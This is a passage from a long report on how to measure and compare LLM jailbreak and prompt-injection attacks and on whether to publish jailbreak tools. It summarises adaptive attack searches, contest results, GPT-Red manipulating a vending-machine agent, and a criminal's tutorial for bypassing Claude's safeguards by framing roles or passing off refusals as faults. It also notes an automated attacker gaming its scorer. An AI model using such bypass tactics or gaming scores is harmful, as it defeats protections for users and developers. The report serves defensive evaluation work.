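The estimate depends on how accurately the two error rates are known. If the specificity were 0.90 instead of 0.95, the same observed 10% would imply a true rate of zero. If the tester had estimated specificity from 100 failed replies and the judge had got five of them wrong, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.89 to 0.98, and the true success rate could be anything from zero to about 9.5%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because the formula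 divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is then close to zero.

The same paper describes an alternative that starts from the human-labelled sample:

true ≈ human rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the full test − judge's rate on the sample)

Here λ is a weight chosen to reduce the uncertainty. For example, if people found successes in 6% of the sample, and the judge reported 11% on that sample and 10% on the full test, a λ of 0.5 would give an estimate of 5.5%. This method avoids dividing by a small number, but it needs labelled replies from the model under test. The Rogan–Gladen correction can reuse error rates measured on another model if the judge makes the same errors on both.

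That condition often looks doubtful for jailbreaks. In a hypothetical example, a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 for two attacks. Attack A really succeeds 20% of the time, and the judge wrongly accepts 2% of its failures, so the observed rate is 19.6%. Attack B really succeeds 10% of the time but produces rambling answers, and the judge accepts 20% of its failures. Its observed rate is 27%, so the less successful attack appears more successful. A tester needs labelled replies from each attack to catch this. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 by hand for any new attack or defence. That is enough to reveal a judge that is badly wrong but, as the example above shows, not enough for a precise correction.

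The correction also has to match how the test counts successes. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge wrongly accepts 1% of failed replies and its errors are independent, a request that fails on all 50 attempts still has a 39.5% chance of being counted as a success. A judge's errors on similar replies are probably related, so the true figure could be quite different. The tester should measure how often the judge is wrong about each request as a whole, after all its attempts. Reading every recorded success by hand is simpler and removes the false ones, but it won't find successes that the judge missed.

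### When a low rate means the model was confused

Success rates can be hard to interpret even with a perfect judge. When Hong and colleagues sent PromptSecurity's requests unaltered to Ministral-8B, a small open-weight model, it gave harmful answers to 55.2% of them. Under 16 black-box attacks, the average fell to 24.8%, which, taken at face value, would mean that the attacks made the model safer.

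To find out why, Hong and colleagues compared the outcomes request by request. On average, an attack changed 8.7% of the outcomes from harmless to harmful and 38.9% from harmful to harmless. In their examples, a model answered a plain request but failed to understand the same request when it was written as code, reversed text or a picture made of characters. Such a model isn't resisting the attack, since someone could get harmful help from it by asking plainly.

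These attacks turned a harmful answer into a harmless one in 20.3% of cases on the five open-weight models and 4.2% on six hosted models, which are mostly more capable. Confusion probably explains much of this, but not all. One attack uses persuasion in ordinary prose, which needs no decoding, yet it had the second-highest rate of the 16 on the open-weight models, at 27.8%. Perhaps the rewriting softened some requests, or the models treated the persuasive wording as suspicious.

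The choice of requests makes the effect larger. Half of PromptSecurity's 100 requests were chosen because a wider group of models had readily answered them without any attack. An attack can do little to raise the success rate on these requests, but it can easily lower it. Removing them would only hide the problem, because a confused model would then simply get a low score.

A better approach is to report, alongside the total success rate, the share of requests for which the attack turned a harmless answer into a harmful one. That share was almost the same for the open-weight models (21.2%) and the hosted ones (20.4%). The total success rates were further apart, at 36.8% and 26.5%, mostly because the open-weight models more readily answered the plain requests, without any attack. The totals alone would therefore overstate how much better the hosted models resist jailbreaks.

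### Different helpers and unequal budgets

Two tests of the same attack may use different attacker models. In the last column of the ABJ table above, the success rate was 27% when Qwen3-8B wrote the prompts and 61% when Vicuna 13B did. Vicuna is the older and weaker model, but it never refused to help, whereas GPT-4o mini refused 12% of the time and GPT-5.2 14%. Refusals don't fully explain the differences, because the attack succeeded on only about 50% of the requests that the two GPT models agreed to work on.

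This is a problem for anyone who has to replace a helper that no longer exists, as Jailbreak Foundry did with this attack. The replacement may also succeed on different requests. GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same success rate, but both succeeded on only 18 requests. At least one of the four helpers succeeded on 88% of the requests. Some of the gain over a single helper must come from having four tries instead of one, and Hong and colleagues don't report four runs with the same helper for comparison.

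Giving attacks unequal numbers of attempts can reverse their ranking. Nguyen and colleagues first compared DeepInception, which got one reply per request, with an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request and could get up to 25. On Vicuna, the rewriting attack had a 64% success rate and DeepInception had 32%. When they allowed each attack at most five replies, DeepInception had 66% and the rewriting attack had 16%. The number of replies may not fully explain the reversal, because the rewriting attack also went from five separate searches to one, and they ran each version only once.

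Success rates for the same attack can also differ because researchers give it different numbers of chances. The usual GCG test searches for a suffix and then tries the final one once. Beyer and colleagues' 91% for GCG on Llama 2 counts the attack as successful on a request if the suffix from any of 250 steps worked. Both are reasonable ways to test GCG, but comparing their rates directly would be a mistake. Chouldechova and colleagues call this an apples-to-oranges comparison, which they distinguish from poor measurement. A more accurate judge wouldn't help, because the two rates measure different things.

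Equal numbers of replies don't guarantee equal effort either, since some attacks need far more computation to find each prompt. *AdversariaLLM* records the number of queries, the time taken and the number of arithmetic operations, and it measures the effort of finding a prompt separately from the effort of generating replies with it. It also scores the attack at every step, so a tester can plot success against effort. The toolbox concentrates on open-weight models and doesn't yet support added defences such as SmoothLLM. Its companion package, JudgeZoo, is more widely useful because it can be used on its own. JudgeZoo contains 13 judges from earlier papers and warns when a setting differs from the original.

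### What a report has to state

Two success rates are comparable when the tests behind them differ only in what is being compared. For example, a tester comparing two models should use the same attack, requests, budget and judge for both. Readers can check this only if both reports give the settings below, most of which come from the recommendations of Nguyen, Hong and Beyer.

| Setting | What to state |
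| --- | --- |
| Requests | The dataset and version, the number of requests and how the tester chose them |
| Target | The exact model and date, system prompt, filters, temperature and maximum answer length; for a local model, also the prompt format and precision of the weights |
| Attack | The code version, settings and attacker model, and whether the attack had access to the defended model |
| Budget | Attempts per request, number of parallel searches, stopping rule and calls to other models |
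| Judge | The model, its instructions, the material it received and the threshold for success; whether it also guided the attack |
| Judge's errors | Results of a human check, separately for each attack |
| Counting | Whether the rate is a share of requests or of replies, and what happened to failed calls |
| Baseline | The result for unaltered requests with the same number of attempts |
| Harmless requests | How many the target refused or answered badly, especially when testing a defence |
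| Uncertainty | A confidence interval and the results of any repeated runs |

Few reports include all of this, and a short scan of an application doesn't need to. For a quick comparison, the budget, the judge and the baseline are probably the most important. An adequate report might say: "We allowed up to five attempts per request. StrongREJECT, with a threshold of 0.5, recorded successes on 60 of 200 requests with the attack and 14 without it. A person read all 74 recorded successes and rejected nine." The prompts, replies and remaining settings can go in a log file so that someone with a better judge can rescore the replies.

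## Do the tools find what skilled attackers find, and what should a red team conclude?

Even an accurate success rate describes only the attacks the tester ran. Scanners mostly send stock attacks written for other models, while a skilled attacker studies the target and changes approach after each refusal. If skilled attackers often succeed where stock attacks fail, a low success rate from a scanner is weak evidence that a model is safe.

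### Stock, adaptive and human attacks on the same defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison. It reports attacks on 12 recent defences that succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For most of the 12, the originally reported attack success rates were near zero.

Nasr and colleagues tested only two of the 12 defences against jailbreaks. These were RPO, the optimised safety instruction that Hong and colleagues also tried, and circuit breakers. They trained an attacker model by reinforcement learning and gave it the methods section of the paper that described the defence. The attacker sent a prompt, received the target's reply and a score, and revised the prompt. It had five tries per session and 32 sessions per request. It succeeded on 98% of requests against RPO and 100% against circuit breakers.

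Circuit breakers had done far better in the tests described earlier, where even automated Crescendo attacks succeeded only about half the time. Those tests used different requests and scoring, but that probably doesn't explain such a large difference.

Nasr and colleagues tested the other ten defences against prompt injection. For most of them, they ran an automatic search on 80 AgentDojo test cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote variations of the hidden instructions, a critic model scored how close each one came to working, and the program kept a varied pool of good candidates for the next round. The search stopped after 800 queries. The stock attack in the comparison was a single template that comes with AgentDojo.

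| Defence | Template on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Template on GPT-5 Mini | Search on GPT-5 Mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Repeating the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard (a filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard (a filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON (a second run that checks for hidden instructions) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

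The template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so someone who tested only the defended model could have wrongly credited the defence for the template's failure. On Gemini, PIGuard and MELON stopped the template completely, but the search still worked in most cases. PIGuard made the search less successful on both models, but Gemini completed only 39% of ordinary tasks with PIGuard on, compared with 74% without it.

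The gap between a good scanner and a skilled attacker is probably smaller than the table suggests, because a scanner has many templates, not one, and the search received the filters' confidence scores, which an outside attacker would not normally have. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among the search's attacks, which used familiar encodings, formats and disguises. The search's advantage seems to have come from fitting known methods to the target, so a scanner can include the right technique and still miss the version that works.

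Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. They tested the automatic search on 29 of the same scenarios. The template worked on none of these and the search worked on 69%, while for each scenario at least one person succeeded. This comparison favours people, because many of them tried each scenario and the search ran only once.

Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded on 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than it. The search was therefore roughly as good as a strong individual attacker, and much of the human advantage came from having many people with different ideas.

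### How long experts need on commercial models

Most of the 12 defences came from research papers, and Nasr and colleagues tested them one at a time. Commercial services usually combine several defences. The UK AI Security Institute has experts attack these services and records how long they take to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests. The institute's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the experts found one in every system they had tested.

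Some models now take much longer to jailbreak. The report compares attempts to jailbreak two leading models, released six months apart, with requests about biological misuse. The first took an expert 10 minutes with a publicly known method, while the second took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. An up-to-date scanner could plausibly have broken the first model but would probably have missed the weakness in the second.

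Protection also depends on the company and the subject. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, said that recent models from some companies took about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours. A summary of the talk gives five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Davies pointed out that a model can therefore look robust in its developer's report and then produce toxic text on social media soon after release. The institute also found almost no correlation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack in data from one public competition.

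Some newer models have held up better in automated tests. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, broke known jailbreaks into parts and used a program to recombine them into several hundred thousand prompts. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes the results on four models. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject, such as cyber attacks, and estimated what it would cost an attacker to find one.

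The program found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at an estimated cost of less than $300 each. The estimated cost was $24 for Grok's cyber safeguards. The program found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000, if one exists.

FAR.AI also compared random combinations with expert-guided ones. According to the technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the expert-guided ones produced about ten times as many universal jailbreaks on the two weaker models but still none on the two stronger ones. This is good evidence that expertise helps, even when the expert works with known techniques. It doesn't show that an expert who invented a new technique would fail on the stronger models, and FAR.AI says it held back some attacks.

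Attack success rates can also differ between single messages and conversations. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* tested 15 models with both. The success rate on Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.19% with single messages and 11.16% with conversations, and on GPT-5.4 it was 2.74% and 24.68%. On three Amazon Nova models, the rate was lower with conversations. A tester who runs only one kind of test therefore can't infer the result of the other.

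### Competitions and bug bounties

Public competitions bring in far more attackers than a company could hire. Gray Swan, a security company, runs them on its Arena platform, where people compete for prize money by getting anonymous models to break their rules. In a month-long contest in spring 2025, participants attacked AI agents based on 22 models. Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, or about 3.4%. It reports successful attacks on every model, at rates from 1.47% to 6.49%.

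The organisers then built a benchmark from the contest's attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that these attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time across all the agents tested. The same agents could therefore look fairly safe or almost defenceless, depending on whether the success rate covered everybody's attempts or only attacks chosen because they were effective. Zou (2025), a Gray Swan researcher, reported in the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security* that 15% to 50% of attacks also worked on other models.

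Current models still break in these contests, though some do so rarely. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that the share of messages that produced a break in the November 2026 challenge ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Of the 4,508 red teamers the tracker lists, only 1,179 achieved a break. A company that asks a few employees to attack its chatbot for an afternoon could therefore easily find nothing.

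A fall in successful attacks could partly reflect a smaller pool of skilled volunteers. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, that in 2024 clever red teamers could usually jailbreak even the best-defended models within about a day. Models have since become much more robust. Attacks on agents now also require more technical skill, and fewer people are both able and willing to attempt them.

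Developers also run bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report weaknesses. Before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, an external bounty produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing, according to the company's account in HEAL Security. Within days of the release, Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed the model's safeguards by using several AI agents working together.

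Anthropic disputed this, telling SecurityWeek that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, public information. The confusion may have arisen because Fable 5 passes suspicious requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) supports the hacker's claim, at least in its title.

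Both sides could be partly right, because a few forbidden answers are much easier to get than a universal jailbreak. The screenshots don't refute the bounty result, which doesn't rule out that someone could get a forbidden answer. A tester who attacks a service like this should record which model wrote each reply.

### GPT-Red

In July 2026 OpenAI announced an automated attacker that it says does much better than people. *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model trained mainly for prompt injection, so the results are only indirect evidence about jailbreaks. OpenAI had already used reinforcement learning to build an attacker for its Atlas browser agent (*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, 2025).

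GPT-Red learned through self-play. In each training scenario, it controlled something that an AI agent would read, such as part of a file, a banner on a web page or the body of an email. It earned a reward for making a defender model fail, and the defender earned one for resisting the attack and finishing its original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find better attacks. OpenAI says it used as much computing power for this training as for some of its largest post-training runs.

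OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people on a copy of an earlier Gray Swan contest. With GPT-5.1 as the target, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that in the original contest, 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and every model failed at least once.

Nasr and colleagues found the opposite, with people collectively beating the automatic search. However, GPT-Red had special training, while the earlier search used an ordinary model with instructions. The two studies also used different targets and scenarios. OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts GPT-Red or the people had, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap came from skill. Still, the difference between 84% and 13% is large enough that it would be unwise to assume people are still better at prompt injection.

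OpenAI also had GPT-Red attack an AI agent that runs a vending machine in the company's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulated copy, then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. GPT-Red's direct attacks now work only 0.05% of the time against the resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but it measures resistance to the attacker that the model trained against. Nasr and colleagues warn against building a defence to beat any particular attack, because a model can learn to resist one attacker and remain vulnerable to others. FAR.AI failed to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is more independent evidence of the model's strength, though on a different problem.

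OpenAI keeps GPT-Red inside the company, so other testers can't run it. They can use the attackers in tools such as PyRIT or train their own, but GPT-Red's results don't show how well those attackers would perform.

### What a clean scan shows

Suppose a scanner sends 100 independent requests, and none of the attacks succeeds. If each had the same chance p of success, the chance of this clean result would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

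(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0295

The true success rate could therefore be as high as about 3%. This upper bound is approximately 3 ÷ n for n independent tests without a success, so a tester would need about 3,000 such tests to lower it to 0.1%.

The 3% applies only to those attacks, on requests like the ones tested and with the same settings. It doesn't cover attacks missing from the scanner. GPT-5 Mini would have passed any number of tests with AgentDojo's template, but the search succeeded in 75% of cases.

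The bound also assumes that the requests are independent. If the 100 requests are ten requests worded ten slightly different ways, the number of independent tests may be closer to ten, and the bound rises to about 26%. Repeating each request causes a similar problem. garak tries each prompt five times by default, so a tester who entered all 500 replies into the formula would get a bound of 0.6% from only 100 different prompts.

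The judge can also miss successes. If it detects 80% of them, an upper bound of 3% on the observed success rate becomes 3% ÷ 0.8, or 3.75%, for the true rate.

The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's bounty. If testers had found universal jailbreaks at a steady average pace, 1,000 hours without one would be consistent with up to about three per 1,000 hours, or one every 330 hours or so. The pace probably wasn't steady, since people learn as they go, but a well-funded group could pay for 330 hours of work.

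A small chance of success becomes important when an attacker can keep trying. With a 1% chance per try, the chance of at least one success in 500 independent tries is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

or about 99%. The table applies the same formula to some of the rates above.

| Success per try | Where this rate came from | Tries for a 50% chance | Tries for a 95% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6.49% | Weakest model in the 2025 agent contest | 11 | 45 |
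| 1.47% | Strongest model in the 2025 agent contest | 47 | 203 |
| 0.3% | Strongest model in the November 2026 contest | 231 | 998 |
| 0.05% | GPT-5.6 Sol against GPT-Red | 1,386 | 5,990 |

These figures are only illustrations, because some requests nearly always fail and others succeed easily. If one request in a hundred always worked and the others never did, 500 tries at one of the others would all fail. An attacker who learns from each refusal may need fewer tries than the table shows, while one whose account gets blocked after a few suspicious messages may never be able to make that many.

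### Which tests to combine

No single test covers everything, so a red team needs several, and the cheap ones can run more often.

A maintained scanner is a good regression test, a test that checks whether a change has broken something that used to work. The team saves a set of prompts and runs it whenever someone changes the model, system prompt or filters. The team should look at each subject separately, because a single average could hide differences between them. When FAR.AI compared Grok 4.3 with Grok 4.5, the number of expert-guided universal jailbreaks for biology fell from ten to zero, but the number stayed about the same or rose in the other four subjects.

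The team should add a small set of current attacks that work in different ways, such as a disguised request, a long conversation and an attacker model that revises its prompts. The attacks that Jailbreak Foundry rebuilt had success rates from 0% to 94% on the same model, so four unrelated attacks make a better test than ten versions of one role-play prompt. The set also needs new attacks from time to time, because developers train their models against old ones.

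Neither of these replaces adaptive testing by a person or an AI agent. Nasr and colleagues recommend telling human attackers exactly which defences are in place. This makes the test harder for the defender and saves time the testers would otherwise spend guessing.

Their results also help set a query budget. When the automatic search worked, the median number of queries before the first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and defence. Most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. About 200 queries per goal is therefore a reasonable start, and several separate searches are probably better than one long one, since results varied a lot between runs. These numbers come from prompt injection on 2025 models. Testing a well-defended current model may take much more effort, including days of expert work if a jailbreak could help someone cause serious harm.

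People should read every success that the judge reports, and a sample of the failures, because an automated attacker can learn to exploit the scoring. In one of Nasr and colleagues' tests, the attacker had to make the target write a certain phrase. It raised its score by repeating the phrase many times, which didn't really test the defence.

Written scoring rules make the human check more consistent. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes Scale AI's method. Reviewers first grade the request without seeing the reply, because a harmless reply can make a request look innocent. Then they grade how much the reply would help an attacker, based on what the attacker would still have to supply. They score a conversation as a whole, since three partial answers may add up to a working tool.

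Confirmed jailbreaks also differ in seriousness. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed a rating system similar to those security teams use for software flaws. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the system grades a jailbreak by the capability it gives an attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. By these criteria, one universal jailbreak for biological weapons should count for more than 50 jailbreaks that only produce rude poems, although an attack success rate would count those as 50 successes.

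Finally, the team should test the same version of the system for over-refusal. Otherwise, it could fix every jailbreak it found by making the product refuse so often that it became useless. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones in a single score, so that a model can't come first by refusing everything. Scale AI's reviewers write requests on one topic in four ways, with different levels of risk, and check that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises.

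### When a routine scan is enough

One could reasonably object that all this is excessive for most organisations. Many models still fail basic tests, and a scan finds those failures with little effort. In September 2026, Oathout and colleagues found large differences between six models without using an adaptive attacker. They sent the models 1,849 fixed, single-message prompts about cyber misuse. The weakest, an open-weight model, gave harmful answers to 44%, while the two best gave them to fewer than 1%.

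FAR.AI's results support the objection too. Some of the building blocks used to break Grok 4.5 came from public forums and code repositories, and FAR.AI thinks someone could find them in about 15 minutes. The UK AI Security Institute also found recent systems that failed against basic, widely available jailbreaks. Real attackers will often try these first, and many won't go further.

The objection is right that if a scanner finds a jailbreak and a person confirms it, the weakness is real, however crude the attack. Scans are also good at catching accidents, such as an edited system prompt or a filter someone forgot to switch on. For a shop's chatbot that has no access to private data and runs on a well-protected model, regular scans plus a few hours of manual testing are probably enough, because the worst likely outcome is an embarrassing screenshot.

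A clean scan is much less useful when a model is likely to face determined attackers, or when a developer wants to claim that a new defence works. The defence may have been designed around the same public attacks that the scanner sends, as many of the 12 defences in Nasr and colleagues' study were. A clean scan is also less useful for comparing the best-protected models. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so its results don't show which is harder to break.

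## Does publishing jailbreak tools help defenders more than attackers?

Anyone, including people who want to misuse a model, can download garak, PyRIT and most other jailbreak tools. Publishing general testing software probably helps defenders more than attackers, because criminals seem able to write jailbreaks without it. But the evidence about criminals is thin, and the case for publishing is weaker when a release includes working prompts for very dangerous requests.

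### The case for publishing

Companies have an incentive to play down flaws in their own models, so outsiders need to be able to test them. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) adds that a company's safety team may be too small and too uniform to anticipate problems for users around the world. Its examples of useful outside research include GCG, PAIR and translating requests into low-resource languages.

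Outsiders can also compare companies. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* showed how much the cost of a jailbreak varies between companies. Customers could hardly have learned this from the companies' own reports, since each company tests its models in its own way. However, FAR.AI held back some of its attacks, so this is an argument for independent testers more than for public tools.

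Public code also makes it easier to check claims about attacks and defences. *Jailbreak Foundry* rebuilt attacks and showed that a tester who works from a paper alone can end up with a much weaker attack than one who also has the original code. Withholding code therefore hinders attackers too, but lacking the code made little difference to the simplest attacks, which are the ones an unskilled attacker would probably try.

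Small developers and academics would lose the most if public jailbreak tools disappeared. OpenAI could afford to train GPT-Red and keep it in-house, but a start-up adapting an open-weight model, or a university group with a few graphics processors, depends much more on what others publish.

### The case against publishing

A good tool reduces the skill an attack requires. *Jailbreak Foundry* warns in its impact statement that making known attacks easier to reproduce and run at scale may also make misuse easier.

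Anthropic's draft scale for rating the severity of cyber jailbreaks considers how easily an attacker can find out about them. A public technique gets the maximum score on this factor, while one that a trusted researcher keeps confidential can score zero, so publishing a jailbreak can raise its severity rating. Like the Frontier Model Forum's rating system, the scale also considers the capability that attackers gain, how widely the jailbreak works and how easy it is to use. Releasing a jailbreak as a finished program could raise its score for ease of use.

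But if a jailbreak gives attackers nothing new, the scale rates it as informational, however public it is. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used software. If a jailbreak had got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else could, it would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. By this reasoning, publishing a jailbreak for a weak model does little harm, and the main danger comes from models that can do things no other tool can.

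Another objection is that a published attack may keep working indefinitely on open-weight models. A company can add a filter to a model that it hosts, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. The 30 attacks in *Jailbreak Foundry* succeeded on an average of 71.4% of requests to Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model.

This objection is correct but easy to overstate, because someone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing, or download one already trained that way, such as Dolphin. A jailbreak library adds little for that person. It matters more for people who can paste in a prompt but can't retrain a model, and for businesses that offer an open-weight model to the public without adding filters.

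### The comparison with Metasploit

People who defend publication often compare jailbreak tools with Metasploit, a free collection of ready-made attacks on known software flaws. Security staff use it to check whether their own systems are vulnerable, and criminals use it too. Supporters argue that if such tools were not published, criminals would still have other ways to attack, while defenders would lose a cheap and realistic test.

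The comparison assumes that defenders can fix what they find. A software flaw is usually a mistake in a particular piece of code, which its developer can correct without removing anything useful. But many jailbreaks exploit abilities that make a model useful, such as following instructions or reading code, so blocking those jailbreaks can also block legitimate work.

In June 2026 the US government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Willison quotes the security expert Katie Moussouris, who had read the White House's report on the jailbreak. She said Fable 5 refused to review some code for security problems but complied when the researchers asked it to fix the code. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts for testing the fixes.

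The government imposed export controls on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. It restored access on 1 July, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Anthropic says less capable models could identify the same flaws in its tests, so the jailbreak had not exposed any special ability.

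Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Moussouris argued that removing the ability would make the model worse at fixing bugs. A typical software patch doesn't make the software less useful in this way.

Experts disagree about how hard jailbreaks are to fix. Google has said that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026), Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks based on a few examples. Both could be right, since a filter may stop a known technique quickly while the underlying weakness remains.

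Jailbreaks of hosted models are in one respect easier to deal with than software flaws, because a company's filter update reaches every user immediately, whereas a software patch protects only the people who install it. The comparison with Metasploit therefore understates how easily defenders can respond for some hosted models and overstates it for open-weight ones.

### What criminals appear to use

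The most detailed recent case involves a Russian-speaking criminal known as Trim. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) describes research on Trim by the security company Cato Networks. On 31 March 2026, Trim posted a tutorial on a Russian-language forum with six methods for getting past Claude Opus's safeguards. One was to establish an innocent professional role before introducing the harmful request. Another, which Trim claimed worked 90% of the time, was to restart the session and pass off the earlier refusal as a technical fault.

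By 21 June, Trim was advertising a product called AI Pentest Checker. It used jailbroken Claude Opus 4.8 to look for serious weaknesses in websites, and used GLM-5, a Chinese open-weight model, to write reports on how to exploit them. It also ran 14 conventional security scanners, including the open-source tools Nuclei and ffuf. Trim had bought access to Claude from a reseller for $4.

Mascellino's account doesn't mention any open jailbreak library. Trim apparently wrote up the methods personally, and they resemble the role-play and gradual escalation that people have used for years. If so, taking PyRIT or garak offline would not have stopped this product.

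The case doesn't show that criminals ignore such libraries. Trim may have learned from published research, and other criminals could use a library without mentioning it. Much of the story comes from Trim's advertising, so it is unclear how well the product worked or whether anyone bought it.

However, Trim used open-source scanners for the conventional part of the work and expected other criminals to want a finished product. Criminals evidently value software that saves them effort, so a sufficiently convenient jailbreak tool could attract them too.

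Trim also had alternatives. The tutorial recommended switching to models such as Kimi or GLM-5 if Claude kept refusing. An attacker who can get adequate help from a less protected model has less need for an elaborate jailbreak.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. These reports make the danger more credible, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't say where either group got its techniques.

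Libraries could also become more valuable as AI agents learn to build on them. *Claudini* (2026) reports that an AI agent with a library of 33 earlier attack methods improved on them far more than an agent that started with a single method. Publishing a library could therefore greatly strengthen both defenders' tests and real attacks.

### Ways to release an attack

Researchers don't have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

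| Practice | What others receive | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full release | Code, prompts and settings | Attackers receive them too |
| Placeholders | The method, without working prompts | Others can't repeat the exact test |
| Access on request | The full material, if the researcher approves them | Well-connected people may find it easier to get |
| Delayed disclosure | Details after the developer has had time to respond | The developer may not respond |
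| In-house use | At most a description and results | Outsiders can't check or use the tool |

*Claudini* defends its full release by arguing that the risk is limited because its attacks need access to a model's gradients, and that keeping vulnerabilities secret only helps attackers who would find them anyway. The first reason is fairly strong for closed models, since adversarial suffixes usually transfer poorly to them. The second depends on how hard the attack is to find, so it is plausible for role-play prompts but less so for a new universal jailbreak that takes an expert many hours.

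Placeholders work best when the method matters more than the wording. A paper can explain PAIR's loop of attacker, target and judge without printing a successful prompt. If an attack depends on small details of its instructions, removing those details may prevent others from reproducing the result. Hagendorff and colleagues accepted this drawback when they withheld the full instructions for the reasoning models they used as attackers.

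Sharing code only on request lets a researcher exclude obvious bad actors, but someone has to decide who qualifies. Longpre and colleagues describe this problem in companies' programmes for giving researchers access to models. They report a strong impression that knowing OpenAI employees helped applicants get in, and they note that some people without connections received no reply. A small research group might make similar mistakes and would have even less time to check applications.

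The usual compromise in software security is delayed disclosure, in which the researcher tells the developer privately, waits for a fix, then publishes. Zou and colleagues did something similar when they warned four companies about GCG before releasing their paper. The practice works only if developers accept reports, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that many don't have a suitable channel. They wrote that, as of August 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) either excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws or had no such programme.

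Barton-Cooper had tried one of the alternatives in October 2025, when he emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of jailbreaks that concern chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But participants must be accepted into the programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Under Anthropic's agreement, they need the company's consent to discuss a jailbreak, even one it has already fixed. A participant who finds that the same jailbreak works on another company's model might not be free to warn that company.

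After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic opened a less restrictive channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks, though it doesn't pay for reports. Anyone can submit one without a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want similar channels for other subjects, and eventually an independent organisation to receive reports, rate them and warn every affected company. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for developers and could benefit from more outside testing, but the restrictions he and Barton-Cooper describe are in the companies' published rules.

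An early version of such a system exists. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports to CERT/CC, a centre that has coordinated fixes for software flaws since 1988. Developers still have to choose to take part.

For most attacks, a sensible policy would be to publish the method and code but withhold working prompts for severe harms until the developer has had a fixed time to respond. Waiting for a fix makes less sense with an open-weight model because existing copies won't change. In that case, the researcher has to decide whether the prompts would give attackers something they couldn't easily get by other means.

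### What testers are allowed to do

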